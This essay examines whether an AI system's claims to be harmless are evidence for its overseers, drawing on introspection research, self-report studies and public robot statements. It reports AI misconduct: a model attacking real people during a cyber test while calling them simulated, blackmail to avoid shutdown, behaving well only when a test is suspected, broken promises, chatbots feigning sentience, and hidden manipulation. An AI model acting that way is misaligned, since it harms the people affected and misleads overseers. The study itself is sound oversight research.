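An AI agent's claim to be harmless is weak evidence for someone deciding how closely to supervise it. The agent will probably say it is safe if asked, but a dangerous system can give the same answer as a safe one. Language models' descriptions of themselves also reveal more about AI assistants in general than about the particular model. A system's training and its behavior in realistic tests are better evidence.

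### What sincerity means for a machine

A sincere person says what they believe. Philosophers disagree about whether machines have beliefs as people do, so this section uses a narrower definition, in which a machine's statement is sincere if it matches what the system internally represents as true. This kind of sincerity doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A language model turns text into patterns of numbers called activations, and researchers can sometimes tell from these whether the model represents a claim as true.

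An agent's statement that it will not hurt anyone raises three separate questions:

1. Does the statement match what the system internally represents?
2. Is that representation accurate?
3. Does the statement help to predict what the system will do?

An AI system's claim to be harmless can be sincere and still false. Suppose an email agent sincerely tells its owner that it never deletes messages without permission. If its developers trained it only on short tasks, it may still delete a full inbox without asking during a long one. Even a perfect lie detector would not have flagged the report, because the agent was not lying. The owner and the agent can also mean different things by "harm", as do VIKI and the people it locks in their homes in *I, Robot*.

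Even an accurate self-description may predict little. An agent can correctly report that it has no plan to deceive anyone, then form one a week later when honesty gets in the way of its task. A statement can also be reliable even if the system never examined itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives the example of a model that has not inspected its own architecture but may accurately call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. Lindsey calls such a report ungrounded, because the fact it describes did not cause it.

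A safety label on a kettle is also ungrounded in this sense, but it is good evidence if manufacturers can put it only on kettles that have passed a test. Its value as evidence depends on how rarely it appears on dangerous kettles.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A driver who waves another across a narrow bridge is believable because neither wants a crash. Cheap talk is much less informative when a speaker with bad intentions has as much reason to offer reassurance as one with good intentions, as in stories about false friends.

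A calculation with invented numbers shows how little such a statement may be worth. Suppose a buyer thinks that a new system has an 80% chance of being harmless. Suppose also that 99% of harmless systems say "I am harmless" when asked, and that 95% of harmful ones do. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are harmless and 792 of those make the statement. The other 200 are harmful, and 190 of them make it too. The chance that a system which says it is harmless really is harmless is therefore:

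792 ÷ (792 + 190) = 0.81

The buyer's confidence has risen from 80% to about 81%. It would change far more if the system did not say it was harmless. Only 8 harmless and 10 harmful systems would not say so, so the buyer's confidence would fall to 44%.

How much a piece of evidence should change the buyer's estimate depends on how much more likely a harmless system is to produce it than a harmful one. For the system's statement that it is harmless, that ratio is 99 to 95, or about 1.04. For a pass in a demanding test that 90% of harmless systems and 9% of harmful ones would pass, the ratio is 10. A pass would raise the odds that the system is harmless from 4:1 to 40:1, a probability of about 98%.

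Asking the system again after its first reassurance adds almost nothing, because the same training shaped every answer. If the answers were independent, ten reassurances would raise the buyer's confidence to 86%.

In this example, a harmful system is any system that would do harm, even if it claims to be harmless. Suppose that half of the 190 harmful systems that claim to be harmless are lying and half are sincere but wrong. A perfect lie detector would remove the 95 that are lying, leaving 792 harmless systems and 95 harmful ones. The buyer could then be 89% confident that any one of the remaining systems is harmless. The lie detector would therefore help, but less than the demanding test.

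The figures of 99% and 95% are only illustrative. If harmful systems often said they were harmful, or revealed it unintentionally, a reassuring answer would be stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on whether models have any information about themselves that would make harmful and harmless ones answer differently.

### What language models can detect in themselves

A language model would be introspecting if it reported on its own internal states through some route that an outside observer doesn't have. Researchers have found signs of this in narrow tasks. Lindsey added a pattern of activations representing a concept to a model's internal state, without changing the text it was given, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes did. Lindsey concludes that models can report accurately on their internal states but do so inconsistently, and that some apparent introspection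 is certainly made up.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal state at one of several positions in a text without changing the visible words. The researchers found components inside the model that influence whether it reports the change and which position it names. This is good evidence that an internal change can cause a report about that change.

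On a sceptical reading, models detect only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open-weight models often misclassified this as tampering, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, and a more capable system might do better.

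Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so the models could have succeeded without any knowledge of their own activations.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. In one study it describes, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another study, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, but their judgements matched the probabilities they assigned to those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

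Asking a model about its internal state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers shifted models' internal states along directions linked to emotions, and the models' numerical ratings of those states moved as expected. But the rating question itself changed the states. The paper therefore advises against using a self-report as a measure unless researchers have shown that it tracks the state the model was in before the question.

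None of these abilities would be enough to support a claim of harmlessness. An injected concept is present in the model's activations when the question is asked, but harmlessness is a pattern in what a system would do across thousands of situations, most of which it has never faced. A model might detect every change in its current state and still have no internal record of how often it would lie under pressure.

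### How well self-descriptions match conduct

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on such dispositions. It compares what language models said they would do with what the models did in nine tests of behavior such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and cheating to get a better score. The study used nine models and ran three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of twelve versions.

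One test measured how often models gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of many school and university subjects. The researchers also asked each model to estimate its own rate for each subject, then calculated the correlation between the estimated and measured rates across subjects.

Across the nine tests, the average correlation between self-description and conduct was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well (0.28). The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it at least as well too (0.35). If a model had inside knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should have predicted its behaviour better than either of these.

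The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. On the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models' estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their estimates for AI agents in general. In a test of dangerous tendencies, they denied misbehaviour almost every time when the question named a particular model, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement that it would not do something should not reassure anyone.

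Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training a model further on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour more accurately, but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

The correlations measure whether a model can predict in which situations it will do worse, not whether it can tell if it is dangerous overall. The researchers also had to leave out cases in which a model's behavior barely varied, so some of the safest models contributed little to the results. Those models' claims to be harmless may be true even though they have no special insight into themselves. Models did better, with an average correlation of 0.22, when they had to say in which of two situations they would be more likely to misbehave. A user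 might learn more from asking an agent where it is most likely to go wrong than from asking whether it is safe.

Other comparisons find similar gaps in ordinary behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they usually handle everyday tasks, such as what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's demands. The option a model chose most often only partly matched what it did most often. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own traits were inconsistently related to their behaviour. For several traits, a higher rating generally went with less of the behaviour.

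People who have seen a model's output may disagree with its account of itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that all 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential. Among the nine models the researchers examined most closely, self-ratings agreed with human ratings only on wordiness. On every other trait, the two were unrelated or inversely related.

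An AI system may consistently claim to be harmless and still cause harm. According to *The Personality Illusion* (2025), the training that turns a language model into an assistant gives it a stable and coherent self-description, but this self-description only weakly predicts what the model does. People tend to trust someone whose account of themselves never changes, but a language model's consistency may simply be a product of training.

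Some studies find that models' stated preferences predict their behaviour in particular settings, so self-reports are sometimes useful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes picking out the more reliable ones by checking whether a model's statements about its preferences and its actual choices have a shared cause inside the model. It tries this on 32 pairs of specially trained models. An auditor could use such a test to support or discount a system's claims, but it requires access to the system's internal workings, which an ordinary customer lacks.

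### Right answers before a wrong action

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. In July 2026, AISI was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During one test, the model tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise, and described them in its reasoning as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs, and that the usual cyber safeguards were off.

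The institute published its investigation in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the model just before the attack and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the situation.

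After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. After 16 edits, it still kept attacking in every observed run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depends partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in three models when the question was only whether the target was real.

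The model answered correctly, so it could recognise the harm. Nobody had asked it to predict its own behaviour, so its answers were not strictly self-reports of harmlessness. But an overseer who heard it say that such an attack would be wrong could easily have concluded that it would not carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 safe may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. They had no access to the details of that training, so this remains a hypothesis.

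The incident also makes sincerity harder to define. During the task, Mythos 5 often argued that its target was simulated, usually on poor grounds. For instance, it inferred that the target must be an AI from signs that would fit a human using AI tools equally well. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported continuing the attack, which they describe as a form of "motivated reasoning". If the model did represent the target as simulated then, a statement that it was hurting nobody would have been sincere but false. When the researchers asked it separately, the same system gave the opposite answer, so it may have no single, stable view for its statements to match.

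A system's conduct is also imperfect evidence, because the system may behave well only when it suspects a test. In 100 similar simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real. In the earlier example, a test that 90% of harmless systems and 9% of harmful ones passed raised the buyer's confidence to 98%. If half of the harmful systems recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, about 55% of harmful systems would pass, and the buyer's confidence would rise only to 87%, which is still higher than the 81% that comes from asking the system.

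### Models that have learned from stories about AI

A language model learns to write from human text, including novels, film summaries and arguments about whether AI will be dangerous. When a chatbot says that it only wants to help, it may be continuing a pattern from many stories about loyal robots. Its words may resemble Baymax's because the training text described characters like him, though a user might take the resemblance as a good sign. Blandfort and Pawar think that something like this explains their results. In their view, models have learned a shared picture of how AI assistants behave, and the main stages of training don't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

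Stories could also affect what models do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave each version thousands of short scenarios and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The version trained without most discussion of AI, including text about villains such as HAL 9000, chose it 31% of the time.

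Adding text about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and adding text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. The good examples also worked on scenarios they had not been written to match, lowering the rate from 40% to 6%. The bad examples made no difference there. After all the copies received the same further training as assistants, the copy with the good examples still did much better than the ordinary one, at 9% against 34%.

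Tice and colleagues wrote this text to show AI systems handling the same kinds of dangerous choice as the test, and most of it was not about characters like WALL-E. It included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. They also rewrote more than 5,000 pieces of out-of-copyright fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked far less well than the targeted text, and the researchers describe the results as negative. They suggest that such stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that their small models could not apply lessons from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

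In the test, the models chose between two written descriptions of what an AI might do, and did not carry out either. The experiment therefore shows that text about AI changes a model's answers about what an assistant would do, but it is weaker evidence that such text changes how a working agent behaves.

Anthropic has run tests that come closer to measuring how a model behaves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model has tools and can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think earlier Claude models treated such a scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. Consistent with this, one model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

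The researchers then trained models on made-up stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, yet misbehaviour in the scenarios fell significantly. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These stories were written around specific principles, which may be why they helped when the rewritten classics did not. The two experiments also used different models, tests and amounts of text, so the comparison is loose.

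Training documents can change a model's statements, internal representations and actions together. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of a model on non-fiction-style documents that described the users of AI as either helpful to others or exploitative. After training, the copies endorsed the descriptions, and a measure based on their activations suggested that they also represented them as true. In a simulated investment game, copies trained on documents about exploitative users entrusted less money to strangers than copies trained on documents about helpful ones.

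The model's questionnaire answers did not always match its behavior. Copies given text about exploitative users expressed less trust on the questionnaire, yet gave strangers more money in a game than the original model did. Kumar and colleagues did not find this mismatch when they repeated the game with a second model.

These experiments help answer the worry that an AI system is merely echoing fiction when it describes itself as kind. If training on stories about good AI improves how a system behaves as well as how it talks, its claim to be harmless may be true, and the stories may be part of the reason. People also learn some of their values from stories, and we don't usually dismiss a person's honesty because they learned it from a children's book.

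But the system's claim to be harmless adds little to what a buyer could learn from its training. Suppose that good evidence about the training raises the buyer's confidence that the system is harmless from 80% to 90%. If harmful systems with the same training would still call themselves harmless 95% of the time, hearing the claim raises that confidence by less than half a percentage point. A harmful system could make the claim because, as Kutasov and colleagues warn, a model may memorise its constitution without internalising it. Such a model could describe its good character as fluently as one that acted on it.

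## How people judge such claims against the stories they know

Most people who hear an AI system call itself harmless know little about its training or test results, so they may judge the claim by stories they know. Suppose a new AI agent tells its owner, "I would never do anything to hurt you." An owner who thinks of Baymax might feel reassured, but one who thinks of HAL 9000 might become suspicious, because false friends in stories say such things before betraying someone.

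### Why neither reading yields to evidence

The false-friend reading is hard to refute because a dangerous agent could have a reason to give almost any answer. It might deny bad intentions to deceive its owner, or stay silent to avoid giving itself away. Months of good behaviour are also consistent with this reading, since HAL ran the ship without trouble before it turned on the crew.

Counting a statement against the agent is an error when harmless agents make it just as often. No observation could then show the suspicion to be wrong. Probability theory rules this out, because someone's confidence before asking a question must equal the average of their confidence after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the earlier example, a buyer who is 80% confident that a system is harmless moves to 81% if it says so and to 44% if it does not. Since about 98% of the systems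 say they are harmless, the weighted average is 80%. If every possible answer would lower the buyer's confidence, then 80% was too high.

By contrast, it is usually sensible to disregard an agent's denial that it is harmful, because a harmful agent can make that denial as easily as a harmless one. The denial could even count as evidence against the agent if harmful agents volunteered it more often than harmless ones, but only records of real agents could establish that.

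An owner who sees an agent as a loyal helper reasons in a circle, believing its reassurance because it seems kind and then treating the reassurance as further proof of kindness. Stories can also lead owners to excuse bad conduct. An owner who remembers WALL-E's disobedience, for example, may assume that an agent had a good reason for ignoring an instruction.

People may dread AI in general and still believe what a polite chatbot tells them. The students in Budapest thought of *Terminator* far more readily than of friendly machines, yet in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people told that a chatbot was caring were twice as likely to believe the description as people told that it was manipulative.

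### Three public reassurances

In September 2020, the *Guardian* published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" It was credited to the language model GPT-3 and argued that people need not fear AI, but humans had chosen that message. According to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, the prompt asked for 500 words on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". It also supplied a human-written introduction containing the essay's most direct reassurance: "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me."

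Liam Porr, a computer science student, ran GPT-3 eight times, and the editor combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. In *California Magazine*, Laura Smith quotes Porr as saying that all the content came from the model's output, "but not verbatim".

Readers shared the essay more than 46,000 times, and some found it unsettling. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* called it one of the least convincing opinion pieces its staff had read in a while and said they were terrified. It singled out a line in which the AI promises to "sit in the background" while humans fight each other. Stories about AIs that only pretend to be friendly may have influenced this reaction, but the text gave readers other reasons for alarm. In one passage, the supposed author wrote that humans would program it to pursue misguided goals, and that as a result "I will not be able to avoid destroying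 humankind".

Other critics objected to the editing. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) quotes the researcher Daniel Leufer, who would have preferred to see all eight essays. The commissioning editor told Tobitt that the paper had edited GPT-3's work as it would any human contributor's. But a human columnist has opinions and can complain if an edit misrepresents them. Porr explained that GPT-3 finds the words that most often go with a prompt, so a request for an essay on why people should fear AI would probably have produced one. Whichever story readers had in mind, they were judging the sincerity of a position that GPT-3 had been assigned.

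The robots at a United Nations press conference in Geneva on 7 July 2023 had more freedom in their answers. A reporter asked Ameca, a humanoid robot, whether it intended to rebel against its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting beside it. Ameca's eyes rolled to one side before it replied, "My creator has been nothing but kind to me", and added that it was very happy with its situation. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) presented the event as reassuring, while other people took the eye movement as a sign of irritation.

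*No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (Taylor, 2023) reports Jackson's more ordinary explanation. He said that GPT-3, which supplied Ameca's words, needed about two seconds to produce an answer. His company had programmed the robot to look up and to the left during the pause so that people would not think it had frozen. Because the robot was positioned low, it still seemed to be looking at the reporter. Some viewers interpreted the look as contempt, although it served the same purpose as a loading symbol.

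Ameca's words also fit both templates. A trusting listener hears gratitude, while a suspicious one may notice that the robot's loyalty seems to depend on kind treatment. Jackson rejected both readings, saying that language models have no intentions, good or bad. He sells the robots, so he has an interest in reassuring people, but his account of the pause is specific enough for an engineer to check.

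Another robot, Grace, said that it would not replace any existing jobs. Inquirer's *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* reports that Grace's creator, Ben Goertzel, asked whether it was sure. It said yes, which added nothing to its first answer. Ameca gave better advice when someone asked why people should trust robots, replying, "Trust is earned, not given," according to the United Nations' *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023).

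More recent models also describe themselves as well-meaning. In 2025, Anthropic published findings from interviews with Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, in which the model said it wanted to avoid causing harm. The interviews fed a public discussion about whether an AI could have preferences that deserve moral concern. Nobody wrote the model's opening lines, as someone had for GPT-3, but Anthropic had trained it to avoid harm, and the interviewers chose the questions. The same model also often resorted to blackmail in one of Anthropic's fictional test scenarios. People can still see it as a loyal helper if they dismiss the blackmail as the product of an artificial test, or as a false friend if they dismiss the interviews as an act.

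### Promises from a robot

Public reactions show that people read machines' statements differently, but not how much the statements affect what people do. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested this with 162 students in Pisa and real money. Each student could stay out of a game, which gave both players €5, or go in and leave the decision to a partner. The partner could then take €14 and leave the student with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave the partner €10 and the student a five-in-six chance of €12, so a student who went in would earn €10 on average if the partner rolled.

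The partner was a lifelike robot with a woman's face, a box with a light and a loudspeaker, or the actress who had recorded the voice for both machines. Before the student chose, the partner either made a promise, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word", or gave a message without one, such as "Good luck!" The promise was not binding. The table shows the share of students who chose In.

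| Partner | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Computer box | 74% | 79% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |

The promise made no statistically significant difference with any of the three partners. But with only 22 to 33 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students trusted both machines more often than the actress, perhaps because she was the only partner who could spend the money.

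Cominelli and colleagues conclude that a robot's promise does increase trust among people who see the robot as very human-like, but their evidence is thin. Among students who rated the robot relatively human-like, 11 of 13 went in without a promise, and all 10 went in after one. If the promise had no effect, the two students who stayed out would both have been in the group without a promise about 31% of the time. Students rated human-likeness after the game, so the promise or their own choice may have influenced the rating.

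If the pattern is real, fiction could make machines' self-reports more persuasive by making the machines seem more human-like. In the Linz museum experiment, a short story made visitors see the robot Telenoid this way. A film might do the same for other machines and so make their promises more persuasive, even if it gave viewers no reason to think that real machines do what they say they will.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that leading language models readily break public promises in games when doing so is in their interest. People may cooperate with such models anyway. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play a repeated cooperation game with GPT-5.2. Participants chatted with the model either before every round or only before the first round of each series. Cooperation was high, but no group played without chatting,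 so the experiment does not show how much the chat contributed.

### Chatbots that claim to have feelings

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) found that passages in which an AI expressed its own emotions were strongly associated with higher ratings of how conscious it seemed, while passages that showed empathy were not associated with higher or lower ratings. Participants knew that an AI had written the passages. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) adds that the participants were a small group in Korea, and that self-reflection was also associated with higher ratings and displays of knowledge with lower ones.

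These correlations come from passages that differed in many ways, and they do not show how people respond when a chatbot denies having feelings. A denial might not simply have the opposite effect, because a chatbot that carefully explains why it doubts its own emotions displays self-reflection, which readers associated with consciousness. Someone who expects machines to hide their inner lives could therefore find a thoughtful denial more suspicious than a blunt one.

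Chatbots also adjust such claims to their users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people whose exchanges with chatbots had fed delusions. In the logs of all but one participant, the chatbot said it felt emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One chatbot wrote, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. Every participant misjudged the chatbot's sentience, but the study deals with conversations that went wrong, so it does not show how common this mistake is among ordinary users.

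These users were taking part in a story about an awakening machine, and the chatbot was continuing it. They may have taken its claims as independent confirmation, although their own messages had made such claims more likely.

A chatbot can also present itself without making a direct claim. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed no "thinking" before its replies, thinking that stressed emotional support, or thinking that stressed expertise. Ratings of empathy, understanding and trust differed between the three versions. The researchers chose the kind of thinking each version showed, so a user who took it as evidence of the chatbot's real motives would have been mistaken.

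### Trust in a chatbot with a hidden aim

People often credit a chatbot with good intentions even when researchers have instructed it to manipulate them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Each participant's chatbot had no hidden aim, a harmful hidden aim or a beneficial one, and either did or did not tailor its advice to the person's profile. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Existing methods for detecting manipulative language did not predict how far their beliefs moved, so a conversation that looks harmless may still have had a large influence.

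A follow-up, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), measured perceived intentions directly. The 488 American participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky investments. After the third reply, 238 of them, chosen at random, saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They then saw labels on its manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and the likely motive.

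The other 250 people received no warning. They rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.02 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 among people who saw the warnings. Their beliefs also moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 in the warned group. Most unwarned participants evidently did not recognise that the chatbot was only pretending to be on their side.

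The warnings lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, more than the 0.52 drop in ratings of how capable it was. Participants' intention to act on its advice also fell by 0.52 standard deviations. Lyons and colleagues likewise found that a security robot's stated intent affected trust, but in the chatbot study the information about intent came from a third party and contradicted the chatbot's manner.

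Even participants who had been warned questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their 1,927 messages. They disputed the content of its advice in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. People can resist manipulation by noticing that the advice is poor, without thinking of a fictional AI like HAL.

Smith and colleagues did not test the same warnings with an honest chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether people could tell a justified accusation from a false one. The interface took its information from the manipulative chatbot's plan for each reply, which ordinary users could not see.

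In everyday use, trust may depend more on habit than on what a chatbot claims about itself. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 frequent users of AI for emotional support through diaries, chat transcripts and interviews. Their trust grew from their understanding of how such systems work, a sense that they controlled the conversation, and familiarity with a chatbot that adapted to them. The chatbots' warm and persuasive style also seemed to make users less likely to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. Both templates might matter most in the first few conversations, before users have experience to go on.

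### An experiment that varies both story and claim

None of these studies varied both the story people saw and the machine's statement about itself. An experiment with two versions of each could test whether the story changes how people judge the statement.

Researchers could start with the film comparison suggested earlier, randomly assigning participants to see the robot betray its owner or stay loyal. In what looked like a separate study, each participant would then set up a real shopping agent to spend money they had earned for taking part. For half of each group, the agent would introduce itself with "I am safe, and I will always act in your interest." For the other half, it would describe its functions at the same length. Participants would decide which of ten kinds of action the agent could take without their approval.

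The invented averages below show what different views predict for the number of actions allowed.

| View | Loyal robot, no claim | Loyal robot, claim | Treacherous robot, no claim | Treacherous robot, claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither story nor claim matters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the story matters | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| People take the claim at face value | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Any unprompted reassurance arouses suspicion | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
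| The story decides how people read the claim | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The claim has opposite effects in the two groups only in the last row. There, it adds one permission after the loyal robot and removes one after the treacherous robot, so the effects differ by two. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 2.5, researchers would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the effects differed by only half a permission, researchers would need about 3,100. The larger sample is the safer choice because single films have changed attitudes so little so far.

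A third group should watch a film with no machines in it. Comparing the three groups would show whether the loyal robot raised trust, as the claim about benevolent characters requires, or the treacherous one only lowered it.

The researchers could also test how readily participants revise each reading in response to evidence. After the agent had worked for a while, half of the participants would see a clean activity log and half would see one with an unauthorised purchase. If the loyal-helper template makes people excuse misconduct, participants who saw the loyal robot should withdraw fewer permissions than the others after seeing the purchase. If the false-friend template makes people discount good conduct, participants who saw the betrayal should add fewer permissions than the others after seeing a clean log.

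### Whether suspicion is fair

If people dismiss every reassurance from an AI, they will disbelieve an honest system even when it tells the truth. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credit, and distrusting a system because of HAL comes close to that. This can wrong the system only if it has interests. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) warns that people who fail to recognise a sentient AI might change its memories or preferences without its consent, or design it to suppress its real desires. Treating every self-report as a trick would make such mistakes harder to discover.

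Blanket suspicion of AI can harm people even if no AI is sentient, since they may reject help that would have benefited them. Suspicion also spreads easily from one AI to others. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less after learning that one chatbot had manipulated them, although most assistants had done nothing to them.

The argument for default suspicion is that misplaced trust can do far more harm than misplaced doubt. Caviola notes that an AI with bad aims could persuade people that it is sentient in order to gain freedom and power, and that people who believed it might oppose safety measures as "brainwashing". Another reason for caution is that Mythos 5's conduct contradicted its own answers about harm.

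How much caution makes sense depends on how much harm the system could do. After hearing an agent's reassurance, the buyer in the earlier example still thinks there is a 19% chance that it is harmful. Suppose that checking its work takes £1 worth of time and would prevent any damage. If a harmful agent could cost the buyer £20, the expected loss without checks is £3.80, so checking is worthwhile. If it could cost only £3, the expected loss is 57p, and the buyer would do better not to check. Suspicion by default therefore makes more sense for an agent with access to a bank account than for one that chooses music.

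It is hard to tell honest systems from manipulative ones by their words alone. When two of the researchers working with Smith independently labelled manipulation in 100 chatbot replies, their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them scored at most 0.11. This is a reason to apply the same checks to every agent with the same powers, as companies audit accountants they have no reason to distrust. Uniform checks protect the owner without accusing an honest system of lying. This approach is less helpful when the precaution is to retrain or delete a system that might be sentient, because doing so could cause serious harm.
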